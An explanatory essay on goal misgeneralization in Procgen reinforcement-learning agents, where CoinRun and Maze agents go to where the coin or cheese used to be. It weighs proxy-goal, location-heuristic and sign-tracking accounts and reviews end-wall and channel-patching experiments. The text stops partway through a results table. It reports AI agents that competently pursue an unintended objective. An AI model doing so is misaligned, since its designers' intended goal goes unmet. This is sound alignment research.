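# Why Procgen agents go to the place where reward used to be: proxy goal, location heuristic or sign-tracking

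## What the agents were trained to do and where they went

CoinRun and Maze are simple video games in which researchers train and test artificial agents. In CoinRun the agent has to collect a coin, and in Maze it has to find a piece of cheese. If the coin or cheese is in the same part of every training level and an experimenter then moves it, the trained agent often keeps going to the old place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented this as a case of goal misgeneralization, in which the agent still acts competently in new levels but does something other than what it was rewarded for. The agent may have learned a wrong goal, or merely a habit of heading one way. Some animals behave in a way that looks similar when a signal for food draws them away from where the food arrives.

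### Reward, policy and value

Reinforcement learning uses reward to train an agent. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which in these games is a picture of the screen, and picks an action. The game then advances and returns a number, the reward, which is nearly always zero. The agent picks actions using its *policy*, which gives every possible action a probability in every situation. One play of one level is an *episode*, and training changes the policy to increase the average reward per episode.

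Later reward counts for slightly less than earlier reward. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, training tries to raise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Langosco and colleagues set it at 0.999. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, who introduced CoinRun, put the length of a well-played level at 50 to 500 steps. At the start of a level, then, a coin worth 10 counts for about 9.5 if it is 50 steps away and for about 6.1 if it is 500 steps away. So the objective pays for getting the coin and for getting it soon. It has no term for the right-hand end of the level.

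When a single reward arrives after several hundred actions, it is hard to tell which of them helped. Actor-critic methods deal with this by giving the network two outputs. The *actor* outputs the action probabilities, so it is the policy. The *critic* outputs one number, the *value*, which estimates how much discounted reward is still to come from the present situation. The training algorithm compares what followed an action with the critic's estimate. It makes the action more probable in that situation if things went better than estimated, and less probable if they went worse. It also adjusts the critic's estimates towards the rewards received. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the actor-critic method used to train these agents, keeps training stable by limiting how far one update can shift the action probabilities.

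After training, only the actor moves the agent, although researchers can still read the critic's estimate. Langosco and colleagues built both outputs on one shared convolutional network (a neural network that scans an image for local patterns). They gave it no memory, so each action depends only on the current frame. The reward does not appear in that frame, and the network no longer changes in their main tests, so an agent that reaches the old place and gets no reward there cannot learn from it.

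### Procgen, CoinRun and the altered Maze

Both games belong to Procgen, a suite of 16 games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built it at OpenAI because they suspected that agents with high scores on older benchmarks had partly memorized particular sequences of moves, and they described it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An algorithm generates the layout, obstacles and backgrounds of each level, so researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on levels it has never met. In all 16 games, the agent receives colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses from the same 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games.

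In the Procgen paper, agents trained on small sets of levels memorized them. They scored much better on their training levels than on new ones in almost every game, and closing that gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and each run took roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor. With that many levels, memory of individual layouts is a poor explanation for anything their agents did.

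CoinRun is a side-view platform game. The character starts at the far left and has to get past saws, chasms and enemies that pace back and forth. A coin lies at the far right, next to a wall. Touching it gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. The original game always put the coin there, so Langosco and colleagues could train on ordinary CoinRun levels and had to alter only the test levels.

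In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained policies on blanked-out images to find out what score an agent could get without seeing the game. In CoinRun, such a policy averaged 5 points out of 10, which gives an idea of how far an agent can get using position alone. Since the coin is the only source of reward, the policy must have collected it in about half the levels, presumably by running and jumping to the right regardless of obstacles.

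Maze needed more changes. In the original game, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese placed at random in a maze of between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 squares. Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels so that the cheese was always in the top-right corner. They also trained a series of fifteen variants, which Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later analysed in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. For network *n*, numbered from 1 to 15, the cheese was on a random free square within the top-right *n* by *n* block of the maze. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and reaching the cheese yields 10 points and ends the episode. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct path joins any two squares. If the cheese lies off the path to the corner, there is one square where the mouse has to turn towards either the cheese or the corner.

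### Moving the coin and the cheese

For the CoinRun test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random place the agent could reach. The agent still jumped the chasms and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents from several training runs, each with a different random seed, did the same.

It does collect some of the moved coins, because a coin often lies on the way. The researchers therefore worked out how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would touch it. Their agent touched the coin somewhat more often than that, so seeing it may have had a slight effect. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that, unlike the first, had memory. They trained it from 10 random seeds and tested each result on 1,000 episodes. The agent's reward was nearly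 the same whether or not the coin was visible. The algorithm, network and test levels all differed between the experiments, so it is hard to say why only the first agent seemed to respond to the coin. Both agents showed the same main tendency, which makes it unlikely that the behaviour is specific to PPO or to agents without memory.

The Maze results vary more. As in CoinRun, the mouse trained with cheese always in the top-right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the *n* = 5 network, trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. They kept only the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside that area and the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the rest it mostly headed for the corner region, and in some it reached neither. The *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 networks did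 not pursue cheese outside the 5 by 5 area.

"The Maze agent" is a family of networks, and a finding about one may not hold for another. Networks trained with the cheese confined to the smallest regions generally go to where the cheese used to be, but this is the less common outcome for the network that researchers have examined most closely.

### How this differs from plain failure

An agent scores zero whether it falls into the first chasm or clears every obstacle on the level and misses the coin, so Langosco and colleagues counted two outcomes separately. They recorded a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck without reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end.

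The same agent can fail in both ways, depending on what the experimenter changes. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a three-dimensional game that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learns to do so by following a partner that knows the order. When they turned the image the agent sees upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead swapped the partner for one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully from sphere to sphere and lost points at each. The agent kept most of its skills in the second test, just as the CoinRun agent can still clear obstacles, and observers are tempted to talk about goals because these skills survive.

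### Four descriptions and the questions behind them

Langosco and colleagues say the CoinRun agent learned a *proxy goal*, an unintended objective that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Here the proxy would be reaching the right-hand end of the level. A simpler description is that the agent learned a *location heuristic*, a rule that turns what it sees into a direction or region to move towards. This description does not assume that the agent pursues the place as a goal.

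The levels can also be described as *underspecified*, because they did not distinguish between a policy that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level. Another description compares the agent to an animal. In *sign-tracking*, an animal approaches and handles a signal that predicts food, although it doesn't need to do so to get the food. On this description, the agent is similarly drawn to features that predicted reward. A difficulty with the comparison is that the agent collected its reward at the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, and no separate signal came before it.

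These descriptions look like rivals, but they answer different questions.

Observing an agent on enough test levels shows what it does. Much of the discussion of goals in this literature concerns only this behaviour. Langosco and colleagues use the term *behavioural objective* for the reward function that an agent appears to optimize, and Shah and colleagues state that their definition of a goal requires no internal representation of one and no "desire" to pursue it.

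To find out which mechanism drives the agent, researchers have to examine the inside of the network, as Mini and colleagues did, or devise a test in which two mechanisms would lead to different movements. Langosco and colleagues ran such a test when they let the CoinRun agent walk through the end wall to see whether its actor and critic agreed.

The training levels and the reward together allowed this outcome. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal does clearly worse on the intended objective. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is distinguishing, since the quickest run to the far end may miss the coin. When the coin is against the end wall, an agent that goes to the end also reaches the coin, so it loses no reward. Adding even a few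 levels with moved coins to the training changes the outcome a good deal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyze whether goal misgeneralization is possible, but they do not model which policy a learner will arrive at.

The ordinary CoinRun levels would have rewarded a coin-seeking agent just as well, so they cannot explain why training produced an agent that goes where the coin used to be. The explanation must be the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to arrive at some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or brings reward more often. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents on more than a hundred different sequences of tasks and found that salient features of the rewarded object largely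 determine what an agent later pursues. Their model of this is partly inspired by theories of animal conditioning, and it comes closer to the sign-tracking comparison than other work on such agents.

Several of these descriptions can be true at once. The levels are underspecified whatever the network contains. Cue capture, if it occurs here, would explain how the location came to control the agent's behaviour, and it requires underspecified levels. The proxy goal and the location heuristic are also compatible if "goal" means only a pattern in behaviour, because a network with only a tendency to move right will look, in nearly every CoinRun level, as if it is trying to reach the end. They conflict if "goal" means a target that the network represents and steers towards. An agent with such a target should stop when it gets there, or turn back if it overshoots, while an agent with only a tendency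 to move right should keep going.

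## The claim that the agent learned a proxy goal

Langosco and colleagues argue, roughly, that the agent learned a proxy goal. It stays competent in levels it has never seen, and its paths through them look more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output of an arbitrary policy. Because it runs past the coin, they conclude that this reward isn't the one it trained on. In their terms, the agent's behavioural objective differs from the *intended objective*, which is reaching the coin.

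The CoinRun agent's competence is the easiest part of the claim to accept. It would need its skill with obstacles whatever its goal was, so an observer can recognize that skill before deciding what the goal is. The failure rates, though, come from different sets of runs. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck runs on levels like those in training, where the coin was usually at the end, and missed coins on levels where the coin was in a random place.

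The step from paths to a reward function carries more of the argument, and it needs a definition.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues took their definition from *Agents and Devices* by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. An observer who takes this stance treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them, and can often predict what it will do. The stance is very helpful for a program that plays go but not for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone falls in a curve, whereas Newtonian physics does.

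Orseau and colleagues treat this as a comparison between two kinds of description. A *device* description is a direct account of how the system turns inputs into outputs. An *agent* description consists of a reward function and the assumption that the system acts more or less optimally for it. Any system can be described both ways, so they compare how probable each description makes the observed behaviour.

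Let τ be a path through a level, and let p_agt(τ | R) be the probability of that path if the system is pursuing reward function R. The observer doesn't know R, and so averages over all the candidates, weighting each by its prior probability η_agt(R). The same goes for devices *d*:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Langosco and colleagues call these averages the agent mixture and the device mixture. On their definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test levels and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ), on average, for the paths it takes there. The observer can then work out which reward functions are likely:

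η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

The more probable a reward function makes the observed path, the more weight it gains. The result is a posterior distribution over possible behavioural objectives, which may spread belief across many of them.

The devices include every possible policy, so the trained network is one of them. On average, no reward function can predict the network's moves better than the network does. An agent description can be preferred only because it takes less information to specify. "Reach the end of the level" is one of a fairly small number of candidates, while the network is one of an astronomical number. Orseau and colleagues illustrate this with the policy network of the go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game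 of go" is short. By this standard, a network without memory or planning, such as the one that plays CoinRun, can still be an agent.

### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues computed the two mixtures only for a simple 20 by 20 grid where the agent can move up, down, left or right. The calculation is infeasible for CoinRun and Maze. One way to obtain p_agt(τ | R) would be to train a new network on each candidate reward and record where it goes, but they concede that this is intractable.

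A script generates the paths in the gridworld, so no trained network is involved there either. To imitate the Maze agent, the script takes the shortest path from a random start to a fixed square where the goal used to be, while the real goal is somewhere else. To imitate plain failure, it moves at random for 50 steps, but if it reaches the old route to the goal, it follows that route to the end. The agent description allows for mistakes by assuming a best move with probability 1 − ε and averaging over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

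| Path | Agent description | Device description | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, policy reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, policy wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, policy reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The two middle columns give negative natural logarithms of probability, so a lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of *x* means the probabilities differ by a factor of e to the power *x*. For the policy that goes to the old place, the difference is 15.9, so the agent description makes its path about 8 million times as probable as the device description does. For the wandering policy, the device description is the better explanation, at odds of about 14 to 1.

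However, the device description doesn't explain the wandering. Its score over the 50 moves is about 69, the same as guessing one of four moves each time (50 × ln 4). The agent description also fails, with a slightly worse score. Orseau and colleagues got the same pattern from 100 random moves, with scores of 141.6 for the device description and 144.1 for the agent description, against 138.6 for guessing. So a verdict of "device" can mean that a system follows a simple rule or that it follows no rule.

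### Squares, objects and rules

The test confirms that the definition classifies scripted paths correctly. Its implications for a real Maze agent depend on which reward functions and devices were on the list.

Each reward function on the list rewards the agent only for standing on one particular square, which is either a fixed accessible square or whichever square the goal occupies in that run. If the goal is on row 3, column 17, then "reach the goal" and "reach row 3, column 17" give the same reward, and a single path cannot distinguish them. The score measures how efficiently a path leads to some square, so the policy that finds the moved goal and the policy that returns to the old place both score 0.9999. To tell a place goal from an object goal, an observer would have to move the goal over several runs and compute one posterior for all of them together. The posterior would shift towards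 a fixed square if the paths kept converging on it, or towards the goal's square if they followed the goal.

The list leaves out many descriptions of the real agents. It has no reward for getting as far right as possible, touching a wall, or reaching anything yellow.

The devices are even more restricted. Each one detects only whether the square directly ahead, in the direction of its last move, is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. The agent description uses the row and column of the current position, but the devices have no access to their position, so none of them can apply a rule such as "go up in this part of the grid and right in that part". Such a rule is a location heuristic, the main rival to the proxy goal. The odds of 8 million to 1 are therefore only against a device that detects little more than the square ahead, and they leave open whether the Maze agent has a place goal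 or a location heuristic.

### Whether the agent could have done otherwise

Low reward alone doesn't show that an agent was pursuing something else. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a system takes 66 steps to reach a blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the agent description still fits the path much better (72.0 to 83.5, where lower is better). If reaching the balloon had been the intended objective and the episode had ended after 50 steps, the system would have earned nothing. Langosco and colleagues' definition would probably have counted this as goal misgeneralization, even though the system was heading, clumsily, for the right target. The definition should also require that the intended objective explain the path poorly.

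Shah and colleagues include such a condition and don't use the mixtures. They call a model *capable* of a task if tuning, such as a little further training, would get it to do the task well in a short time compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then means that, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

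Requiring capability can change whether the CoinRun agent's behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization. To test for capability, researchers would briefly train the finished agent on levels with moved coins and check that it learns to fetch them much faster than a new network does. If it didn't, perhaps because its visual layers had never learned to pick out a coin, Shah and colleagues would have to call its behaviour a failure of capability, while Langosco and colleagues could still call it goal misgeneralization. The stricter definition seems preferable here, since it makes little sense to say that an agent prefers the end of the level to a coin it cannot detect.

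*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction as a matter of degree. It scores an agent's performance from 0, for random actions, to 1, for the best the agent could do by fully using its capabilities. On such a scale, an agent that could fetch the coin but touches it only by accident would score low for getting the coin and high for reaching the end of the level.

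Neither definition of goal misgeneralization specifies how poor performance has to be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but not low reward, and that Shah and colleagues set no reference value, although they show a random policy's score in two examples. This matters most for the Maze network that reached the cheese in 71.4% of the selected runs, which is low compared with a perfect mouse but high compared with one that ignores cheese. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues do give a useful baseline, the rate at which a policy that couldn't see the coin would touch it.

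To distinguish harmful results from merely imperfect ones, Marklund and colleagues compare an agent's reward with the reward if no agent had been deployed. By that standard the CoinRun agent does no harm, because a level without a player also yields nothing. The agent that followed a misleading partner did worse than no agent, because it lost points. Describing both results as "low reward" conflates whether an agent has the wrong goal with how much harm it does.

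### Many reward functions fit the same paths

A more general objection is that the agent's paths never single out one reward function. Langosco and colleagues accept this, noting that the CoinRun agent might be heading for a tall, left-facing wall rather than the end of the level. They reply that they only need to show that some plausible proxy exists. This reply supports the claim that the agent isn't pursuing the coin, but not the claim that it is pursuing the end of the level.

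Some of the surplus reward functions are harmless. If a reward is the same everywhere, every move is equally good, so the agent description gives every move the same probability and predicts no better than guessing. A reward given only for the exact path observed predicts that path perfectly. But there are about a trillion such rewards for paths of 20 moves, and the gain over guessing disappears if the observer gives them equal prior weight. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid choosing a single reward function. They measure how much more probable a policy is if it comes from optimizing a random reward function than if it is picked at random. This gives a degree of goal-directedness but doesn't identify the goal.

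The troublesome candidates are those that are simple, fit well and differ only in untested situations. Langosco and colleagues draw here on Amin and Singh's work on inferring rewards from behaviour. Some reward functions can never be told apart because one is a rescaled version of the other, so both lead to the same behaviour everywhere. Others lead to the same behaviour in the situations observed so far but different behaviour elsewhere. For example, the Maze mouse starts at the bottom left, so "reach the top-right corner" and "get as far as possible from the start" lead to the same behaviour unless the mouse starts somewhere else.

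An agent's behaviour can also fall between two candidate goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of each one. Always preferring shields to apples therefore worked about as well in training as preferring them only while monsters remained. In 200-step episodes, where the monsters were often gone after a while, the agent still collected too many shields but didn't neglect apples entirely. Shah and colleagues place its goal somewhere in the middle of a spectrum, so it may be too definite to speak of "the" proxy goal for such an agent.

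Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that one can always make a goal more specific by adding another condition, and they see no general way to tell which version a system is pursuing. For example, a mouse that goes for cheese might want this piece or any piece, and it might or might not still go for cheese in a different grid. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

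Orseau and colleagues had already conceded much of this, since their probability depends on the observer's prior beliefs. Some attributions are still better than others. When someone moves the cheese, a cheese goal and a corner goal lead to different turns, so the mouse's turn shows which goal fits its behavior better. Experiments could answer most of the questions that Rajcic and Søgaard raise about the cheese. Nobody can run every experiment, so some versions of the goal will always remain possible, but an observer can rule out many others, including the one the designers intended.

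### A simple rule can score as an agent

Suppose a system moves right 20 times along an empty corridor with a possible goal at the far end. In the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, the device description gives this path a probability of 1 in 1,771. The agent description gives it about 1 in 21, divided by the number of goals on the list. With four goals, as in their experiments, the path is about 21 times as likely under the agent description. With 400 goals, one for every square of a 20 by 20 grid, it is nearly 5 times as likely under the device description. The number of goals the observer considers can therefore change which description fits the same behavior better.

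Orseau and colleagues report a similar reversal, in which a path heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The device description scores 64.5, where lower is better. The agent description scores 30.3 if the observer allows for a change of goal and 92.1 otherwise. Langosco and colleagues didn't allow for a change of goal in their gridworld, so a system with two competing attractions could have looked like a device there.

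*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares goal-directed behaviour with random behaviour and does not consider devices. In its example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The score measures how much better an observer can predict the mouse's moves by assuming that it wants cheese than by guessing. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for a choice between two moves. A mouse that goes there 80% of the time scores 0.19.

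A mouse that always turns right scores 0 for cheese, because it moves towards the cheese half the time, and 0.69 for being on the right-hand side. The measure distinguishes the place from the object, which the gridworld test couldn't do from a single path. But this mouse gets the top score for the right-hand side even though it may have only a fixed habit of turning right.

Defenders of the behavioural approach can reply that this result is not a problem. Orseau and colleagues discuss Dennett's example of a thermostat, which we can describe about equally simply as following a rule ("if it is too cold, start heating") or as pursuing a set temperature. If both descriptions are as short and predict as well, it is hard to see what further fact about behaviour would make one of them correct. That is a good reply when the two descriptions make the same predictions, but it doesn't help when an observer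 has failed to consider the simple rule, as happened with location heuristics in the gridworld.

### What a goal predicts

Showing that a goal fits an agent's behavior well doesn't show that the agent represents that goal internally. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained network itself runs a search for ways to meet an objective. Looking inside the network would provide new evidence, but Rajcic and Søgaard argue that it would be just as hard to tell there how specific a goal is. If researchers found a signal that tracked the corner, they would still have to determine whether it represented the corner itself or the place where cheese usually is.

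In the behavioural sense, "the agent has this goal" means little more than "the agent behaves as if it had this goal". It is easy to find a reward function that fits the agent's past paths, but someone who calls that function the agent's goal is also predicting that it will fit the agent's path on the next level.

In Maze, the only path to the top-right corner usually winds, and a mouse that simply went up or right whenever it could would soon reach a dead end. The mouse trained with cheese in that corner gets there in new mazes, so an observer who assumes it is heading for the corner can predict which way it will turn at each junction. A location heuristic could match this only by using the maze's layout to choose the branch that leads to the corner. Such a heuristic and a corner goal predict the same turns in every ordinary maze.

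"Goal" adds much less in CoinRun, where the two descriptions disagree only in unusual tests such as the walk through the end wall.

People usually expect someone who wants to reach a place to find another route if the usual one is closed, and to lose interest if nothing worth having is there anymore. Psychologists test animals for this loss of interest by spoiling the food and seeing whether the animal still works for it. A reward function for reaching the corner predicts the detour only if we assume that the network will keep acting optimally in situations unlike those it trained in. Shah and colleagues' upside-down test showed that good performance on ordinary levels is weak evidence for that assumption.

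## A place goal, a direction rule, or several attractions at once

A *location heuristic* is a rule about where to move that implies no goal. The term covers at least three rules, which lead to different behaviour when an experimenter alters the level.

An agent with a *direction rule* moves the same way everywhere, for example to the right, except to get past obstacles. Nothing in the rule makes it stop. An agent with a *place rule* heads for a particular part of the level from wherever it is, so it should turn back if it overshoots. An agent with a *landmark rule* approaches something it can see, such as the tall wall at the end of a CoinRun level. If an experimenter put that wall in the middle of the level, the agent would go there.

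In an ordinary CoinRun level, each of these rules takes the agent to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues distinguish directional proxies from location proxies, but they use "location" for both the corner of a maze and the end of a CoinRun level. The wall at the end of a CoinRun level is a landmark as well as a place.

### The end wall in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues tested the critic and the actor separately. For the critic, they compared average value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

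The high value at the end is reasonable in itself, because during training an agent near the end wall was about to get the coin and had few obstacles left to survive. Even a perfect critic would have given high estimates there. The coin's lack of effect is more informative. This critic did not give a high estimate for a coin within reach in the middle of a level or a low one for an end wall with no coin beside it, as a critic that tracked the coin would have.

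To find out which parts of the picture mattered, the researchers calculated how strongly the critic's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and saws and enemies stood out occasionally. This evidence is rough, because a saw sometimes seemed to raise the value, so the researchers ignored each effect's direction and looked only at its size. They also concede that the coin may matter somewhat. *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of a CoinRun network, had used similar methods to find features that detect objects in the game and to examine how these influence the value and the policy. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied attention maps to five kinds of CoinRun agent, but the agents were trained on only 10 levels. Agents can memorize that few, so the maps are a poor guide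 to an agent trained on 100,000.

The critic's input is a single frame, so it can detect the end of a level only from what that frame shows. The wall is the most obvious sign, so what the critic values is better described as a landmark than as a position alone. However, Langosco and colleagues didn't move the wall away from the end, so they could not fully separate the two.

To test the actor, they made the end wall permeable and checked whether the agent would stay there or return to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, but the agent kept going.

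The agent passed through the wall in all 114 cases, which is unlikely to be luck. An agent that stopped at the wall just 3% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of passing through 114 times in a row. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor learned to move right while the critic learned to value being at the wall. They describe the actor's objective as "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the critic uses the wall as a proxy for the coin, which fails when the coin moves, and the actor uses moving right as a proxy for reaching the wall, which fails when the agent can pass through it.

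The test is limited because training could not have taught the agent to stay at the wall. The coin lay next to the wall and ended the episode, so the agent never had to decide what to do after arriving. An agent that represented the wall as its target should have stayed anyway, so the result counts heavily against such a target. But an agent whose goal was to get as far right as possible would also have gone through the wall. For this agent, that goal and the direction rule lead to the same movements, and the rule is the simpler description.

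### Why the actor and critic need separate descriptions

The same network can assign high value to the end wall and still walk through it, because training gives the actor and critic different tasks. The critic has to predict reward, and the end wall is an excellent predictor. The actor only has to choose moves that lead to reward, and in most situations in CoinRun moving right was such a move. A direction rule was enough to earn the reward, so the actor didn't need to learn where to stop.

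Only the actor chooses the trained agent's actions, so saying that the agent values the end wall describes the critic fairly well but is a poor way to predict where the agent will go. Any explanation based on learned value, including cue capture, has to explain how that value came to shape the actor's choices.

### Detours in Maze

A direction rule cannot explain the Maze agent's behavior, because the path to the corner winds and sometimes leads the mouse away from it. This leaves the place rule and the landmark rule, which are harder to separate here than in CoinRun. Some mazes fill only part of the 25 by 25 grid, and padding fills the rest, so the corner of the maze is not always at the same point in the picture. A mouse that finds the corner in mazes of different sizes probably relies partly on the visible edge of the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made all mazes the same size in their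 version of the game, so their agents could in principle rely on position in the picture alone.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a maze network that consistently moved towards the top-right corner even without an explicit goal, so this tendency doesn't depend on seeing cheese there. They also identified features in the network for walls and pathways, which any rule that allows for detours would require.

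Coping with detours does not require anything like deliberation. Because the mazes have no loops, a mechanical procedure can find the route by repeatedly closing every dead-end square except the mouse's square and the corner. When no more squares can be closed, only the direct path between those two remains. Each round needs only information about neighbouring squares, which suits a convolutional network, although a network with 15 convolutional layers could not close very long dead ends this way. It is unknown whether the Maze network does anything similar. Still, the example shows how small the difference between a place rule and a place goal can become, because the procedure is a fixed rule, yet it singles out the corner and finds the way there in new mazes.

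### When the mouse turns towards the cheese

The network that Mini and colleagues studied most closely was trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, so it had to reach that region and then find the cheese. Standing in the corner brought no reward if the cheese was three squares away. Training therefore rewarded some response to cheese, at least at close range, which makes it less surprising that this mouse sometimes pursues cheese elsewhere.

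Mini and colleagues call the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide the *decision square*. For mazes with such a square, they tried to predict from the maze alone whether the mouse would get the cheese, using logistic regression:

p(cheese) = σ(b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The distance d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance between those same two points. The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ all came out negative, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as any of these distances grows.

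The formula was right 82.4% of the time on mazes that weren't used to fit it. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the three distances removes more than a third of the errors. Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the mouse's choice depends on the situation. The remaining errors don't show that the formula is missing something, because the network outputs probabilities, which makes the mouse's moves partly random.

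The effect of distance makes sense if the cheese competes with something else that attracts the mouse, and if the cheese attracts it less from further away. A mouse that cared only about cheese would turn towards it at every decision square, since the corner gives no reward. Discounting would barely change this, because 20 extra steps reduce the value of the cheese by only about 2%.

A mouse that planned its route would count steps, so cheese just behind a wall but 30 steps away would attract it no more than cheese that is 30 steps away and looks distant. If the cheese behind the wall attracts it more, the mouse is responding to how near the cheese looks. Mini and colleagues report that, after controlling for the number of steps, cheese attracts the mouse more when it is closer in a straight line. They describe the pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual closeness.

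This is the least secure of the statistical findings. The straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Accuracy falls from 82.4% to only 81.7% without the straight-line distance and 81.9% without the path distance, but to 75.9% without the distance from the cheese to the corner.

The sign of the straight-line effect is also in some doubt. Mini and colleagues state that it stayed the same when they fitted the model to random subsets of six candidate distances. Yet they print a coefficient of +0.523 for the regression with all six distances and −0.516 for the one with three, so one of these may be a misprint. When they fitted the three-distance model to 13 of the Maze networks, the coefficients for path distance and for the cheese's distance from the corner were negative in every network,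 but the one for straight-line distance was zero in three networks and positive in one. They are confident that path distance influences the mouse and more cautious about straight-line distance. They show two mazes with the same straight-line distances but different path lengths to the cheese, and the mouse is far less likely to pursue the cheese in the maze with the longer path.

At least two things could explain why the distance between the cheese and the corner is the best predictor. The corner may attract the mouse, with cheese adding to the attraction if it lies in roughly the same direction. Or the network may respond less to cheese the farther it is from where it appeared in training. In the second case, the network may detect the cheese just as well but never have learned to act on it in that part of the maze. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell whether it fails to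 detect the cheese or detects it without acting on it.

### Channels that track the cheese

A convolutional network processes an image in *channels*, which are grids of numbers called *activations*. Each activation indicates how strongly some learned pattern is present in the corresponding part of the image. About halfway through, the Maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 of these channels in which a patch of high values followed the cheese when they moved it. Channel 55 was one of the clearest.

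Finding information about the cheese's position in a network is weak evidence that the network uses it. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) describes linear probes, which are simple classifiers, trained to detect from the activations of a different Maze network whether there was cheese at one particular position. The probes scored above 99% on the outputs of the network's main blocks, but they also scored 99.88% after the first convolutional layer, where the network has done little more than filter the image. The cheese is visible in the image, so it would be surprising if a probe couldn't find it.

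Mini and colleagues therefore ran the network on a second maze, copied the activations of the 11 channels, and substituted them for the original ones while the network processed the first maze. If the channels affect the mouse's choices only by encoding the cheese's position, copying from a maze with cheese in the same position should change nothing, and copying from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved.

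Across 200 mazes, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the second maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the mouse's turns, mainly by carrying the cheese's location. They also seem to carry other information that affects its turns, perhaps about the walls, since some moves changed even when the cheese was in the same place.

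A control experiment gave weaker results. This time the researchers measured the average change in the probabilities of all moves at every free square of 30 mazes and did the same for 11 channels picked at random from the remaining channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
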